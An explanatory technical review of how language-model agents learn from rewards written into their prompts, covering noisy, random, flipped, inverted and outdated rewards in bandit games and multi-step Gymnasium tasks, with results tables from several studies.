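# How language-model agents behave when the rewards in their context are random or wrong

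## How a language model learns from rewards written in its prompt

In-context reinforcement learning (ICRL) is a way for a language model to get better at a task without retraining. A program writes the model's past attempts and the reward for each into the model's prompt, and the model reads this record before it tries again. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and shifts towards the actions that receive higher rewards. Conventional reinforcement learning produces that shift by adjusting the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds to text, whereas ICRL changes only the prompt.

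An agent can therefore adapt while it is in use. Many agents built on language models rely on something similar: they store records of their actions and the results, and consult them on later tasks. But the rewards in these records come from test suites, users, other models and sometimes luck, and any of these can mislead. Experiments with random or wrong rewards have given conflicting results, and researchers disagree over whether the models use the rewards at all.

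### One pass through the loop

In *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners*, Monea, Bosselut and colleagues (2024) had language models sort messages from bank customers into 77 categories without giving them the list of categories. In their sample prompt, the first customer writes "It declined my transfer." The model answers "declined transfer", and a program checks this against the right category and adds a line to the prompt marking the answer as correct. The second customer asks about changing a PIN. The model answers "verify top up", and the program adds a line marking the answer as wrong. A third customer then asks what an identity check requires. When the model answers, its prompt also contains the first two messages, its answers to them and the feedback on each answer.

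The verdict on the PIN question rules out one category and leaves 76 others, so the model has to find the right answer by trying. This is the main difference from ordinary in-context learning, where the prompt contains worked examples with the right answers. Trial and error can work well when the verdicts are accurate. In a version of the loop that shows the model a random tenth of its past correct answers, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B (a small open model) rose from 6.2% to 72.2%.

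The reward can also be a number. *PARL* (Menchaca Resendiz and Klinger, 2025) keeps a running log of game moves, with the action, the new game state and a figure such as "Reward: 0" for each move. *Reward Is Enough* (Song, Moeini and colleagues, 2025) puts the word "Reward" before the score of each past answer and adds an instruction either to try something different or to build on the highest-scoring attempts. Its scores come from a fixed rule, a separately trained model, or the same language model grading its own work.

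Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, write the loop down formally. Call an attempt τ (a trajectory: everything the agent saw and did from start to finish) and its reward r. Before attempt number t, the context is

C_t = (τ_1, r_1), (τ_2, r_2), …, (τ_{t−1}, r_{t−1}),

and the model produces the next attempt from the task description and C_t. The weights are the same at every t, so any improvement has to come through C_t.

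A wrong reward stays in the prompt and can affect every later attempt until the program drops it. Monea and colleagues discard the oldest entries only when the model's context window is full, while Kwon and colleagues show the model ten entries drawn at random once the record has more than ten. The agent's choices also determine what enters the record, so if a misleading reward puts the agent off a good option early on, the agent may never collect the evidence that would have corrected the mistake.

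Random rewards can raise a model's accuracy when they are used to update its weights, but this doesn't show that they are harmless or useful in a prompt. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports that training on the MATH-500 problem set with random rewards noticeably raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but did little for Llama 3.1 8B or harmed it. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a partly finished model on random rewards and prompts in which random tokens replaced the maths question. Its accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best run, provided that the prompt kept the instruction to solve a maths problem. The causes are still in dispute (one candidate is that the test problems had leaked into the training data), but on Mao and colleagues' account, random updates sometimes happen to strengthen useful behavior that the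 model already had. ICRL makes no updates, so a random reward only adds uninformative text to the prompt, and deleting that text restores the model exactly as it was.

### Bandits, contextual bandits and multi-step tasks

The simplest setting for these experiments is the bandit, named after the slot machine. An agent faces a fixed set of options, or arms, each with an unknown average payoff. Each round, it picks one arm and sees only that arm's payoff. The usual measure of performance is regret, the reward the agent loses over the whole run by not always choosing the best arm.

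In a contextual bandit, each round also brings a new input, and the best choice depends on it. In the bank message example, the model answers one message and receives a verdict, then gets a different message. In a multi-step task, the agent takes a series of actions, each of which changes the situation it faces next, until the episode ends. The reward may arrive after every step or only at the end. In ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science lessons, the agent has to type many commands, such as "move to kitchen", to complete a task.

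These settings differ in how easily an agent can recover from a wrong reward. In a bandit, it can pull the same arm repeatedly so that the errors average out. In a contextual bandit, the same input may never return, so the agent has to combine what it learned from similar inputs. In a multi-step task with a single reward at the end, a wrong reward gives the agent misleading feedback on every action that led to it.

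### Ways in which a reward can be bad

The shown reward is the number or verdict that the model reads, and the true reward is what the action was actually worth. The two can differ in several ways.

| Kind of reward | What the model reads | Relation to the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Honest but noisy | An accurate report of an outcome that depended partly on luck | Right on average |
| Missing | Past attempts with no reward attached | None, but nothing false either |
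| Random | A value drawn without regard to what the agent did | None |
| Partly flipped | The right verdict, reversed in a certain share of cases (the flip rate) | Weakened |
| Inverted | Good outcomes marked bad and bad outcomes marked good | Fully informative, but backwards |
| Poisoned | Values that an attacker chose so that the agent does badly | Whatever suits the attacker |
| Out of date | A reward that was right when the agent earned it | Right about the past |
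| Misjudged | The verdict of a grader that makes mistakes | Often right, but wrong in recurring ways |

Papers can mean different things by "random rewards". Kwon and colleagues draw them from the rewards that attempts actually earned, so the overall share of high and low scores stays realistic. Menchaca Resendiz and Klinger draw uniformly from the list of possible rewards. In Frozen Lake, a small grid game where reaching the goal earns 1 and every other move earns 0, a uniform draw gives a reward of 1 to about half of all moves, including about half of those that end in a hole. Neither method gives information about which moves are good, but the uniform draw also makes success look common. For inverted rewards, Kwon and colleagues subtract each score from the sum of the highest and lowest possible scores, so a program that passes 90% of its tests appears with a score of 10%.

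Rewards go out of date when the environment changes. *Local Differential Privacy for Sequential Decision Making in a Changing Environment* (2023) analyzes bandits in which the arms' payoffs change over time and the agent sees only corrupted versions of them.

Misjudged rewards are probably the kind that deployed agents receive most often. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies of automatic graders, mostly ones used in training. On MATH-500, one rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no incorrect ones, while a language-model grader rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of incorrect ones. Gupta and Joshi distinguish random errors, whose probability depends only on whether the answer is correct, from systematic errors, which depend on some other feature of the answer, such as its format. For example, a checker that compares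 strings may reject "0.5" every time because its answer key has "1/2".

### What flips do to a yes-or-no reward

For random flips one can work out exactly how much information survives. Suppose an option succeeds with probability m, and each verdict has a probability e of appearing reversed. The model sees a success in two cases: the option succeeded and the verdict is intact, with probability m(1 − e), or the option failed and the verdict is flipped, with probability (1 − m)e. Added together, the shown success rate is

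m(1 − e) + (1 − m)e = m(1 − 2e) + e.

The final e is the same for every option, so it doesn't change which one looks best. The factor (1 − 2e) shrinks the gap between any two options.

A smaller gap takes more tries to detect. The error in an average falls with the square root of the number of tries, so halving the gap means that the agent needs about four times as many. In general the evidence needed grows by roughly 1/(1 − 2e)². The same factor appears in the theory of learning from mislabeled examples, where *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) derives it, up to a logarithmic term, for an algorithm that follows earlier work by Angluin and Laird. Here is what it means for two options that truly succeed 80% and 40% of the time:

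| Flip rate | Better option appears to succeed | Worse option appears to succeed | Gap | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 40% | 40 points | 1× |
| 10% | 74% | 42% | 32 points | 1.6× |
| 20% | 68% | 44% | 24 points | 2.8× |
| 30% | 62% | 46% | 16 points | 6.3× |
| 40% | 56% | 48% | 8 points | 25× |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | none | no amount is enough |
| 70% | 38% | 54% | 16 points, reversed | 6.3×, for the wrong conclusion |

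Flipped verdicts do mild damage at low rates, but the damage grows very fast as the rate rises. An agent with 20 past attempts in its prompt could cope with 10% of verdicts being flipped in many tasks, but at 40% it would need hundreds of attempts to learn as much. The multipliers somewhat understate how many more attempts the agent needs, because flips also make each verdict more variable. This matters most when an answer is simply right or wrong. A single clean verdict would then settle the question, but the agent has to check again if verdicts might be flipped.

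When the flip rate is above 50%, more evidence makes the agent's choices worse, because the rewards it sees favor the inferior option. *MemReward* (2026), which tested flip rates of up to 90% in training, treats its results above 50% as stress tests for this reason. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) finds the same boundary in a mathematical model of training, in which accuracy rises while the signal is informative, drifts when it is neutral, and decays when it is misleading. The boundary should apply to ICRL too, at least for an agent that treats its rewards as correct, because it depends on the share of rewards that are wrong and not on the method of learning.

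Real graders rarely make both kinds of mistake equally often. When the rates differ, Gupta and Joshi multiply the gap by 1 minus the rate of wrongly accepted answers minus the rate of wrongly rejected ones. For the language-model grader above, this is 1 − 0.336 − 0.162, or about 0.5. Its verdicts would be about as informative as verdicts flipped 25% of the time, and an agent would need about four times as much evidence as it would with an error-free grader.

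All of this assumes that the errors are independent, because systematic errors do not average out however many attempts the prompt contains. It also assumes that the agent does not know about the flips. *Corrupt Bandits for Preserving Local Privacy* (2017) studies agents that know how the shown payoffs relate to the true ones. If the rewards were fully inverted, such an agent could flip them back and lose nothing. A language model usually lacks this knowledge and has only the numbers in its prompt.

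### Judging how an agent responds

An agent that learns from wrong rewards still has to be scored on the true ones, because otherwise an agent that pursued wrong rewards would look successful. For this reason, *Bandits Corrupted by Nature* (2022) defines regret by the true payoffs, even though its agents see only corrupted ones.

The agent's score can be compared with a no-history baseline, which is the score of the same model with no past attempts in its prompt. Random rewards carry no information about which actions are good, so a sound learner should ignore them and score about the same as this baseline. It might do slightly better, because its prompt still contains the attempts themselves, which in Frozen Lake, for example, show where each move led.

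Near-random play is a failure only if the model did better without the history, so a result is easy to misread without that baseline. Menchaca Resendiz and Klinger's agent reached the goal in Frozen Lake in 66% of test games when its history held true rewards, and in none when it held random ones. The agent also failed every game with no history at all, so the random rewards left it without the benefit of experience but did not make it do worse.

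An agent can make two opposite errors: it can treat noise as evidence and fall below its baseline, or it can ignore correct rewards. A test with random rewards can catch only the first error, because an agent that ignored every reward would pass. Stable performance under random rewards is therefore reassuring only if the same agent does better with true rewards than with the attempts alone. Inverted rewards are a useful check because, as Kwon and colleagues point out, an agent that learned from its rewards should fall to its baseline or below when they are reversed.

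When the record is short, an agent may fall below its baseline through bad luck. If it tries two options five times each and a coin toss decides every reward, one option will have at least two more successes than the other about a third of the time. A careful learner would lean slightly towards the option that appears better, and might do a little worse as a result. These accidental gaps in success rate shrink as the record grows, so bad luck is no longer a good explanation if an agent stays well below its baseline after dozens of attempts.

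## Bandit games in which the rewards are honest but noisy

Rewards in a bandit game can mislead an agent even when the prompt records them accurately, because each play's outcome is partly random. An arm that gives a reward 60% of the time still fails 40% of the time, and an agent that sees a few of those failures early may give up on the arm.

*Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) tests how well language models cope with noisy rewards. In the main game, called the hard instance, the model presses one of five buttons in each of 100 rounds and receives a reward of 1 or 0. One button gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6, and the other four do so with probability 0.4. An easier game has four buttons, with probabilities of 0.75 for the best button and 0.25 for the others.

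In the hard game, an agent that divided its 100 rounds evenly would have 20 results per button. The difference between two buttons' averages would then typically be off by about 15 percentage points, while the true gap is only 20 points. So a good player can't be sure of the best button by round 100, but it should still be trying the buttons that might be best.

The models were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in their versions of June 2023 and Llama 2 13B, a small open model from Meta. They are all old by now, but most later work on the subject starts from these results. Krishnamurthy and colleagues built 32 prompts from five choices:

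- The story is about pressing buttons or about showing advertisements to users.
- The instructions are neutral, or they hint that the model should balance exploring with exploiting what it knows.
- The history is a raw list of rounds, or a summary with the number of plays and the average reward for each arm.
- The model names one arm, or it gives a probability for each arm and a program draws one.
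- The model answers at once, or it writes out its reasoning first.

### Measuring failure when the rewards are noisy

A game of 100 rounds is too short to compare players by the reward they earn. Scores here are scaled so that 0 is the expected reward from always pressing a worse button and 1 is the expected reward from always pressing the best. Luck alone typically moves a single run's score by about 0.25. Thompson sampling, a standard algorithm that explores well, had a median score of 0.47, and an algorithm that doesn't explore at all had 0.40. Ten runs per player are too few to reliably show a difference of that size.

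GPT-4 with the most basic prompt scored 0.63, which is better than Thompson sampling, although in half of its runs it did not press the best button once in the last 50 rounds. In a given run, it either happened to settle on the best button early and pressed it almost every time, or hardly pressed it at all. Over a short game, the lucky runs can make up for the unlucky ones. But an agent that has stopped pressing a button gets no more evidence about it, so the unlucky runs would probably not improve if the game went on.

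For this reason Krishnamurthy and colleagues measured the agents' choices directly. In a suffix failure, the agent never chooses the best arm again after some early round. The suffix failure frequency is the share of runs in which the agent never chooses the best arm in the second half of the game. In a uniform-like failure, the agent keeps choosing all arms about equally often. To detect this, they take the least-chosen arm's share of plays in each run, average it over the runs, and multiply by the number of arms, so that 1 means perfectly equal play. For a good player, this figure falls over time as the player stops choosing the weaker arms.

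The table gives their results for GPT-4 on the hard game, with ten runs for each prompt and 1,000 for each algorithm. UCB (upper confidence bound) is another standard algorithm that explores well, and Greedy always plays the arm with the best average so far. The last column shows how often each player chose the arm that was leading at the time.

| Player | Median reward | Suffix failures | Least-played arm (1 = equal play) | Rounds on the leading arm |
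|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 0.47 | 1% | 0.28 | 62% |
| UCB | 0.55 | 2% | 0.18 | 76% |
| Greedy | 0.40 | 48% | 0.05 | 100% |
| GPT-4, basic prompt | 0.63 | 50% | 0.03 | 52% |
| GPT-4, hint to explore added | 0.45 | 70% | 0.05 | 59% |
| GPT-4, per-arm averages added | 0.60 | 60% | 0.07 | 99% |
| GPT-4, written reasoning added | 0.35 | 50% | 0.09 | 78% |
| GPT-4, probabilities instead of one arm | 0.33 | 0% | 0.41 | 45% |
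| GPT-4, hint, averages and reasoning | 0.47 | 0% | 0.33 | 69% |

None of the three aids reduced suffix failures on its own. The differences between 50%, 60% and 70% are only one or two runs out of ten, so they don't show that the hint or the averages did harm. Asking for probabilities eliminated suffix failures, but GPT-4 then spread its plays over all five buttons. In a longer test of 200 rounds, its play became no more selective, and it earned clearly less than the standard algorithms.

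Krishnamurthy and colleagues ran the basic prompt 20 times for 500 rounds each to check that suffix failures reduce reward in the long run. More than 60% of these runs ended in a suffix failure, and GPT-4's reward was now well below that of the standard algorithms. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did worse than GPT-4 throughout.

### How one honest reward can end the search

Greedy shows how little bad luck it takes. Suppose a player presses each of the five buttons once, and from then on always presses the button with the best average so far. The best button fails on its one try with probability 0.4. The chance that at least one of the other four pays is 1 − 0.6⁴, or about 0.87. Both things happen together with probability

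0.4 × (1 − 0.6⁴) ≈ 0.35.

The player then moves to a button that paid. That button's average falls whenever it doesn't pay, but it can't reach zero because the button has paid at least once. The best button's average stays at zero, so the player never returns to it. In about 35% of games, one unlucky but honest reward is enough to cause this failure. The table's figure is higher, at 48%, because the player can also fail in other ways, such as when the best button pays on its first try and then pays nothing several times in a row.

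UCB avoids this trap by adding a bonus to each button's average, with larger bonuses for buttons that have been played less. In the version that Krishnamurthy and colleagues used, the bonus is 1/√n after n plays. After one failure, the best button has a score of 0 + 1 = 1, while a button that paid on its first try has 1 + 1 = 2. UCB plays the lucky button next, but if that button goes on to pay 40% of the time, its score drops below 1 after about three plays, and UCB tries the best button again. Thompson sampling has a similar effect. For each button, it randomly draws a payoff rate from those that fit the evidence, then plays the button with the highest draw. After a single failure, a button still has a 25% chance of drawing a rate above one half.

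When the prompt gave per-arm averages but no other help, GPT-4 chose the leading arm in 99% of rounds, so it almost certainly failed in the way that Greedy does. With the basic prompt, however, it chose the leading arm in only 52% of rounds and tended to stay on one arm for several rounds at a time. An agent that overreacted to early luck but read its record correctly would have chosen the leading arm far more often. GPT-4 may have been unable to compute the averages from a raw list, or may not have computed them at all.

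Krishnamurthy and colleagues showed GPT-3.5 fixed histories of 30 rounds and recorded its next choice. This was a poor test because even UCB's choices depended heavily on the source of the histories. UCB picked the least-played arm 46% of the time after random histories, but only 9% of the time after histories it had produced itself.

With most prompts, GPT-4 played the easy game nearly greedily, and this worked well. A gap of 50 points usually shows up within a few plays, so an agent that picks whichever arm is ahead seldom stays on a worse one for long. Success in a game with little noise is therefore weak evidence that an agent would do well in a very noisy one.

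### Per-arm averages as a remedy

On the hard game, only GPT-4 passed both tests, and only with a prompt that combined the hint to explore, the average reward for each arm, written reasoning, and a second reminder to reason at the end of the prompt. Without that reminder, 30% of its runs were suffix failures.

Ten runs without a failure could still be luck, so Krishnamurthy and colleagues repeated the test with 40 runs of 200 rounds. Suffix failures occurred in 3% of runs, and in 12% when they replaced the averages with the raw list and kept everything else the same. The raw-list version had the higher median reward, which again shows that reward is a poor guide to exploration in games of this length. Park and colleagues, whose work Krishnamurthy and colleagues discuss, similarly found that GPT-4 and GPT-4o explored well on the same game when a program had reweighted the rewards in their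 history to correct for how often they chose each arm, and failed when it had not.

In both cases an ordinary program does some of the statistics before the model reads the prompt. This is easy in a bandit with five arms. But an average hardly summarizes anything when each arm has only one or two results, or in contextual bandits such as the bank message task. Someone would then have to decide which past cases are similar enough to average together, which Krishnamurthy and colleagues regard as an open problem in its own right.

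### Do newer models still settle too early?

The evidence on newer models is patchy, but it suggests that the old failures have become milder but have not disappeared. *DORA Explorer* (2026), which proposes a way to make language models explore more without training, still measures suffix failures alongside regret.

Small models can fail badly when they are not allowed to reason. *TextBandit* (2025) described the game and its results in words and asked for short answers. Qwen3-4B chose the best arm 89.2% of the time, compared with 37.5% for the larger Qwen3-8B, 31.6% for Llama-3.1-8B and 25.4% for Phi-2. The weaker models tended to pick an option at random and stay with it after moderately good results. Model size does not explain the results, but the answer format may explain part of them, since Qwen3-8B kept trying to reason when it was supposed to give only a choice.

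*Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) offers a more exact account of this stubbornness. It fits the models' choices with a standard formula from psychology, in which the agent keeps an estimate V of each option's value and updates it after a reward r:

V ← V + A × (r − V).

The learning rate A determines how far each surprise moves an agent's estimate of an option's value. When the options were equally good, the models' fitted rates were between 0.09 and 0.22. At a rate of 0.1, a failure lowers an estimate of 0.50 only to 0.45. A second parameter measures how consistently an agent chooses the option with the higher estimate, and its fitted value was the highest the procedure allowed. An agent with these parameters almost always chooses the option with the higher estimate, even when the difference is small, and it revises its estimates slowly. An option that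 is lucky at the start can therefore stay ahead for a long time. This doesn't lower the agent's expected reward when the options are equally good, but it would if the better option had been unlucky at the start.

The most recent models appear in *Explore or Confirm?* (2026), where an agent chooses which options to measure, each measurement contains random error, and the agent then picks one option. The prompt did not mention measurement error or suggest repeating a measurement. GPT-6.1 Sol, which OpenAI released in September 2026, made picks worth 7.67 on average, losing 0.93 through exploration and 0.16 through final selection. The losses were 0.70 and 0.38 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 1.04 and 0.02 for the older Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model's average pick value and two losses add up to about 8.76, so exploration loss is presumably the value a model missed by never measuring the best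 options. All three models lost more this way than by choosing badly among the options they had measured.

These models ran with reasoning off or at its lowest setting, and in 2024 GPT-4 needed written reasoning to succeed, so the results may understate what they can do. But the same weakness seems to appear in harder tasks. *OdysseyArena* (2026), a set of long tasks whose rules the agent has to discover, includes a manual analysis of 47 failures by Gemini 3 Pro Preview. In 38 of them the agent settled too early on a poor strategy, and in 13 it kept repeating invalid actions despite explicit negative feedback. Because the analysis covered only failures, we can't infer from it how often the agent explored well.

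### When the name of an arm outweighs its payoff

Standard bandit algorithms identify arms only by number, but a language model also reads their names. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) shows that a name can affect the model's choices more than the rewards do. The game lasts ten turns and has three arms, with average rewards of 75, 50 and 25. The main experiments have no noise, so one try reveals an arm's exact reward. The prompt gives the number of plays and the average reward for each arm.

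Austin and colleagues gave the arms several kinds of names. Some were random strings such as "f4tjo5", used as a neutral comparison. Others were ranks (highest, intermediate and lowest) or were based on sentiment or everyday knowledge. To make the names misleading, they swapped the labels of the best and worst arms. In a clothing shop in warm weather, for example, a heavy parka might have the highest reward and a tank top the lowest.

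Their regret score is 0 for an agent that always plays the best arm and 1 for one that always plays the worst. An agent that tries every arm once and then stays with the best one loses 75 of a possible 500 points, which gives a score of 0.15, exactly what UCB scored. The first three columns below are from the version whose prompt describes the task as a bandit problem, and the last is from the clothing-shop version.

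| Model | Random strings | Helpful rank labels | Misleading rank labels | Misleading clothing names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.56 |

Qwen and Gemini played about as well as UCB when the arms were named with random strings, so models of this generation can handle an easy bandit when the names carry no meaning. With misleading rank labels, Qwen scored far below the 0.5 that an agent choosing at random would get.

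The models mostly went wrong because they didn't collect enough evidence. Qwen tried an average of 1.7 of the three arms under misleading rank labels. In the clothing shop with rank labels, OLMo played the worst arm on every turn of all ten runs. An agent that has only seen a payoff of 25 cannot tell that another arm pays 75, and if the arm it is playing is labeled the best, it seems to have no reason to try the others. Greedy gets stuck on a bad arm in a similar way, but because of an unlucky reward rather than a misleading label.

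When Austin and colleagues subtracted 100 from every reward, so that the arms gave −25, −50 and −75, regret under misleading rank labels fell from 0.79 to 0.17 for Qwen and from 0.79 to 0.28 for OLMo. The subtraction did not change which arm was best or by how much. Austin and colleagues suggest that the models learned from their training text to expect good results to be positive, so a negative number prompts them to try something else. If so, a model responds to whether a reward is positive or negative as well as to how it compares with other rewards, and a designer who rescales rewards for convenience may change how much the agent explores.

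When rank labels were misleading, a prompt warning that names may mislead cut Qwen's regret to 0.47, and adding an instruction to explore cut it to about 0.25. The same additions made Qwen slightly worse when the labels were helpful. Per-arm averages still helped in a farming version with random strings, where Qwen's regret was 0.15 with averages and 0.38 with the raw history.

Each condition had only ten runs, so small differences mean little, but the gap between 0.16 and 0.79 is too large to be chance. Gemini's greater resistance could come from the model or from how much it was allowed to reason, because Austin and colleagues limited Qwen and OLMo to 150 tokens of reasoning (roughly 100 words) and put no limit on Gemini. They repeated the experiments with noisy payoffs and found much the same pattern.

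### What training for bandits changes

If prompting is unreliable, one could train a model to explore, as Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) did in *When Greedy Wins* with Qwen 2.5 models of 3 and 7 billion parameters. The training changes the weights, but the trained model plays new games by reading the rewards in its prompt, so its play is still ICRL.

The study compared four ways of training. In supervised training, the model copied worked examples of UCB's calculations. The other three used reinforcement learning, with a training reward based on the arm's payoff, on how the arm's true average compared with those of the best and worst arms, or on whether the model chose the same arm as UCB would. The table shows the 7B model's results over 64 five-armed games with noisy payoffs, each lasting 300 rounds. Suffix failures are games in which the player never chose the best arm from round 150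 onwards.

| Player | Average reward | Best arm chosen | Suffix failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.79 | 63.1% | 0% |
| Copying worked examples of UCB | 1.05 | 81.3% | 6.2% |
| Rewarded with the payoff | 1.01 | 79.8% | 4.7% |
| Rewarded by the arm's true average | 1.01 | 81.1% | 6.2% |
| Rewarded for matching UCB | 1.05 | 85.7% | 9.4% |
| UCB | 1.04 | 80.6% | 4.7% |
| Thompson sampling | 1.00 | 78.5% | 0% |
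| Greedy | 1.01 | 71.7% | 25.0% |

Training raised both the reward and the share of games in which the model gave up on the best arm. The failures are few (9.4% is six games out of 64, and UCB failed in three), so the ranking of the trained models on this measure is uncertain. But Chen and colleagues found the same greedy tendency in the models' choices and written reasoning. The untrained model had no such failures because it never committed firmly to any arm, which isn't a sign of skill. It chose the leading arm in only 65% of rounds.

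The model rewarded for matching UCB shows how the greed can arise. UCB gives an arm with average Q and N plays the score

Q + C × √(log t / N),

where t is the number of rounds so far and C is a constant. Because t keeps growing, the bonus of a neglected arm keeps growing too, and UCB eventually comes back to it. In 98% of its written explanations, the trained model used this formula instead:

Q + C × √(log(N + 1) / N).

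The learned formula omits the number of rounds. With C = 0.5, the value that Chen and colleagues used for UCB, the real formula raises the bonus of an arm played twice from 0.54 in round 10 to 0.84 in round 300. Under the learned formula, the bonus stays at 0.37 until the agent plays the arm again. If two unlucky rewards push the arm's score below that of a steady competitor, the agent may never play it again.

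Chen and colleagues trace the change to the training signal. Late in a game, UCB itself mostly plays the leading arm, so a model can earn most of its training reward by doing the same and ignoring the exploration bonus. The trained model plays better on average but occasionally loses a whole game. Whether that is acceptable depends on the use. A company choosing among advertisements may care only about the average, but an agent that faces a long task once would bear the full loss from a bad start.

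### Rewards that were right and then went out of date

In the games described so far, the best arm stayed the same, so more plays always gave better evidence. When payoffs change, an accurate record of past rewards can mislead an agent for longer than bad luck would, because the old rewards are consistent with each other.

Suppose an agent has played option A 50 times while it paid 80% of the time, and its recorded average for option B is 40%. Then A's payoff rate drops to 20%. If the agent averages all its results, A's average will take about 100 more plays to fall below 40%. If it averages only the last 20 plays, about 14 are enough. But an average of 20 noisy results is often off by 10 points or so, so the agent will sometimes leave a good option because of noise alone. The per-arm averages that helped GPT-4 with noise would therefore make it slower to respond to a change, unless someone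 also decides which rewards are too old to count.

Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, survey research on this problem. They call an item in the prompt valid if the agent makes better decisions with it than without it. By this definition an old reward isn't invalid just because it is old, and a recent high reward may be harmful if the goal has just changed. They list several ways in which a correct record can go wrong:

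- **The reward changes.** A past attempt that scored well becomes an example of what not to do.
- **The environment responds differently.** The record still shows what each action led to, but the same action now leads somewhere else.
- **The actions change their meaning.** A button or software command keeps its name and does something new.
- **The source of the examples changes.** The stored attempts reflect how an earlier or weaker agent behaved more than what the task now requires.

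Delayed feedback makes all of these worse, because the agent has to act on its old record until it sees signs of the change. Changes can also reverse. An agent that keeps only recent results does well if the old conditions never return, but has to relearn them if they do. An agent that keeps everything avoids relearning, but its outdated results can mislead it if the old conditions never return. Run and Ding therefore recommend testing agents both when they should discard old evidence and when they should reuse it.

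Psychologists study a simple version of this in reversal learning, where the better option becomes the worse one partway through. In *Reflection-Bench* (2024), which adapts this and other psychological tests for language models, the options swap their odds after trial 20. The five models that scored below 50 points on this test kept to their earlier beliefs. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) found a weak and variable response to reversal in Centaur, a language model trained to imitate people in psychology experiments. The rewarded option changed after 50 trials, and the rewards contained no noise, so bad luck can't explain why some runs showed no shift at all. Centaur is a poor guide to other models, though, because it was trained to predict human choices rather than to earn rewards.

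A model that learns a rule well may still struggle when the rule changes. *Can foundation models actively gather information in interactive environments to test hypotheses?* (2024) changed the rules of a game without notice halfway through 20 trials. GPT-4o improved steadily before the change but was less good at finding a new strategy afterwards. Gemini 2.5 and Claude 3.7 also struggled when their prompts lacked the summaries and background information included in other tests. Some models did adapt with these additions, so the difficulty seems to lie partly in how the record is presented. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) used a game whose hidden rule changes during play, and all the models except DeepSeek scored better than people. But these models' mistakes came mostly from continuing to follow the old rule, whereas people's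 mistakes were more often random.

Language models can switch quickly if the task has a structure that they can work out. In *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026), the right responses to a set of stimuli all reversed together. In sessions where the models had inferred this pattern, their accuracy dropped to nearly 0% on the first trial after a switch, since they could not yet know about it, and rose to about 80% on the next trial, compared with over 90% for people. The models could infer from a single error that every response had to change. In sessions where they had not inferred the pattern, they adjusted gradually, one stimulus at a time.

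Such fast switching works when an error reliably means that something has changed, but with noisy rewards it usually doesn't. Most of the models in *Reflection-Bench* tended to repeat a choice after a win and change it after a loss. In a game where one option gives a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, an agent that always followed this rule would leave the better option after one play in five and the worse option after four in five. It would recover from a reversal within a round or two, but would still choose the worse option in about a fifth of all rounds, however long the game went on.

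## Random and wrong rewards in Blackjack, Frozen Lake and Taxi

In a bandit game, an agent can check a misleading reward by playing the same arm again, but in a multi-step task it may rarely get that chance. Menchaca Resendiz and Klinger tested their language-model agent, PARL, on multi-step tasks with random rewards in its prompt. They conclude that random rewards stopped PARL from learning in Blackjack, Frozen Lake and Taxi, and that in Taxi it "selects random actions". Their own figures don't support the claim about Taxi, where PARL scored much worse than a random player would. In Frozen Lake, it seems to have repeatedly walked into the same hole.

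### The games and the prompt

The games come from Gymnasium, a library of simple test environments:

- **Blackjack.** The agent draws cards or stops, and tries to get closer to 21 than the dealer without going over. A win earns 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1.
- **Frozen Lake.** The agent crosses a four-by-four grid to the opposite corner. Only reaching the goal earns a point, and falling into a hole ends the game.
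- **Taxi.** The agent drives around a five-by-five grid, picks up a passenger and delivers them to a destination. A delivery earns 20 and ends the game. Each other step costs 1, or 10 if it is an illegal attempt to pick up or drop off the passenger.

The prompt begins with a description of the game, its actions and its possible rewards. The Taxi description includes a map, but the Frozen Lake description omits the positions of the holes. A running log then lists each move, its reward and whether the move ended the game. Menchaca Resendiz and Klinger tried two formats for the log. One used the game's own codes, such as 201 for a particular arrangement of taxi, passenger and destination. The other used sentences, which a script translated from the codes.

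The tests used GPT-4o in October 2024, an OpenAI model that is now well out of date. The agent first played 100 training games, and the log grew after each one. It then played 100 test games with that log in its prompt. The no-history agent saw only the steps of the game it was playing.

The random rewards are drawn uniformly from each game's possible rewards, which distorts some games more than others. In Blackjack the draws average zero, which is close to the true average. In Taxi they average +3 per step, and about one step in three receives the 20 points normally given for a delivery. A 100-step game would therefore appear to include about 33 deliveries, even if the agent made none.

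The paper also covers "incorrect" rewards but doesn't define how they differ from random ones. It has one set of training curves for "random or incorrect rewards", in which the true reward stays low: about −0.5 in Blackjack, 0 in Frozen Lake and heavy penalties in Taxi. We therefore can't tell from these curves how the agent would respond to inverted rewards.

### The results

The table gives average true rewards and game lengths over the 100 test games, with standard deviations in brackets. PPO, DQN and A2C are standard reinforcement learning algorithms. Here they trained small neural networks on about 1,000 times as much experience as PARL had. All Taxi games lasted 100 steps, the maximum.

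| Agent | Blackjack: reward | Blackjack: length | Frozen Lake: reward | Frozen Lake: length | Taxi: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PARL, true rewards | 0.20 (0.94) | 1.5 (0.66) | 0.66 (0.47) | 6.37 (0.89) | −696.6 (28.23) |
| PARL, random rewards | −0.12 (0.94) | 1.5 (0.69) | 0 (0) | 3.86 (0.46) | −807.5 (103.11) |
| PARL, no history | −0.07 (0.93) | 1.7 (0.80) | 0 (0) | 3.34 (0.97) | −568.9 (64.95) |
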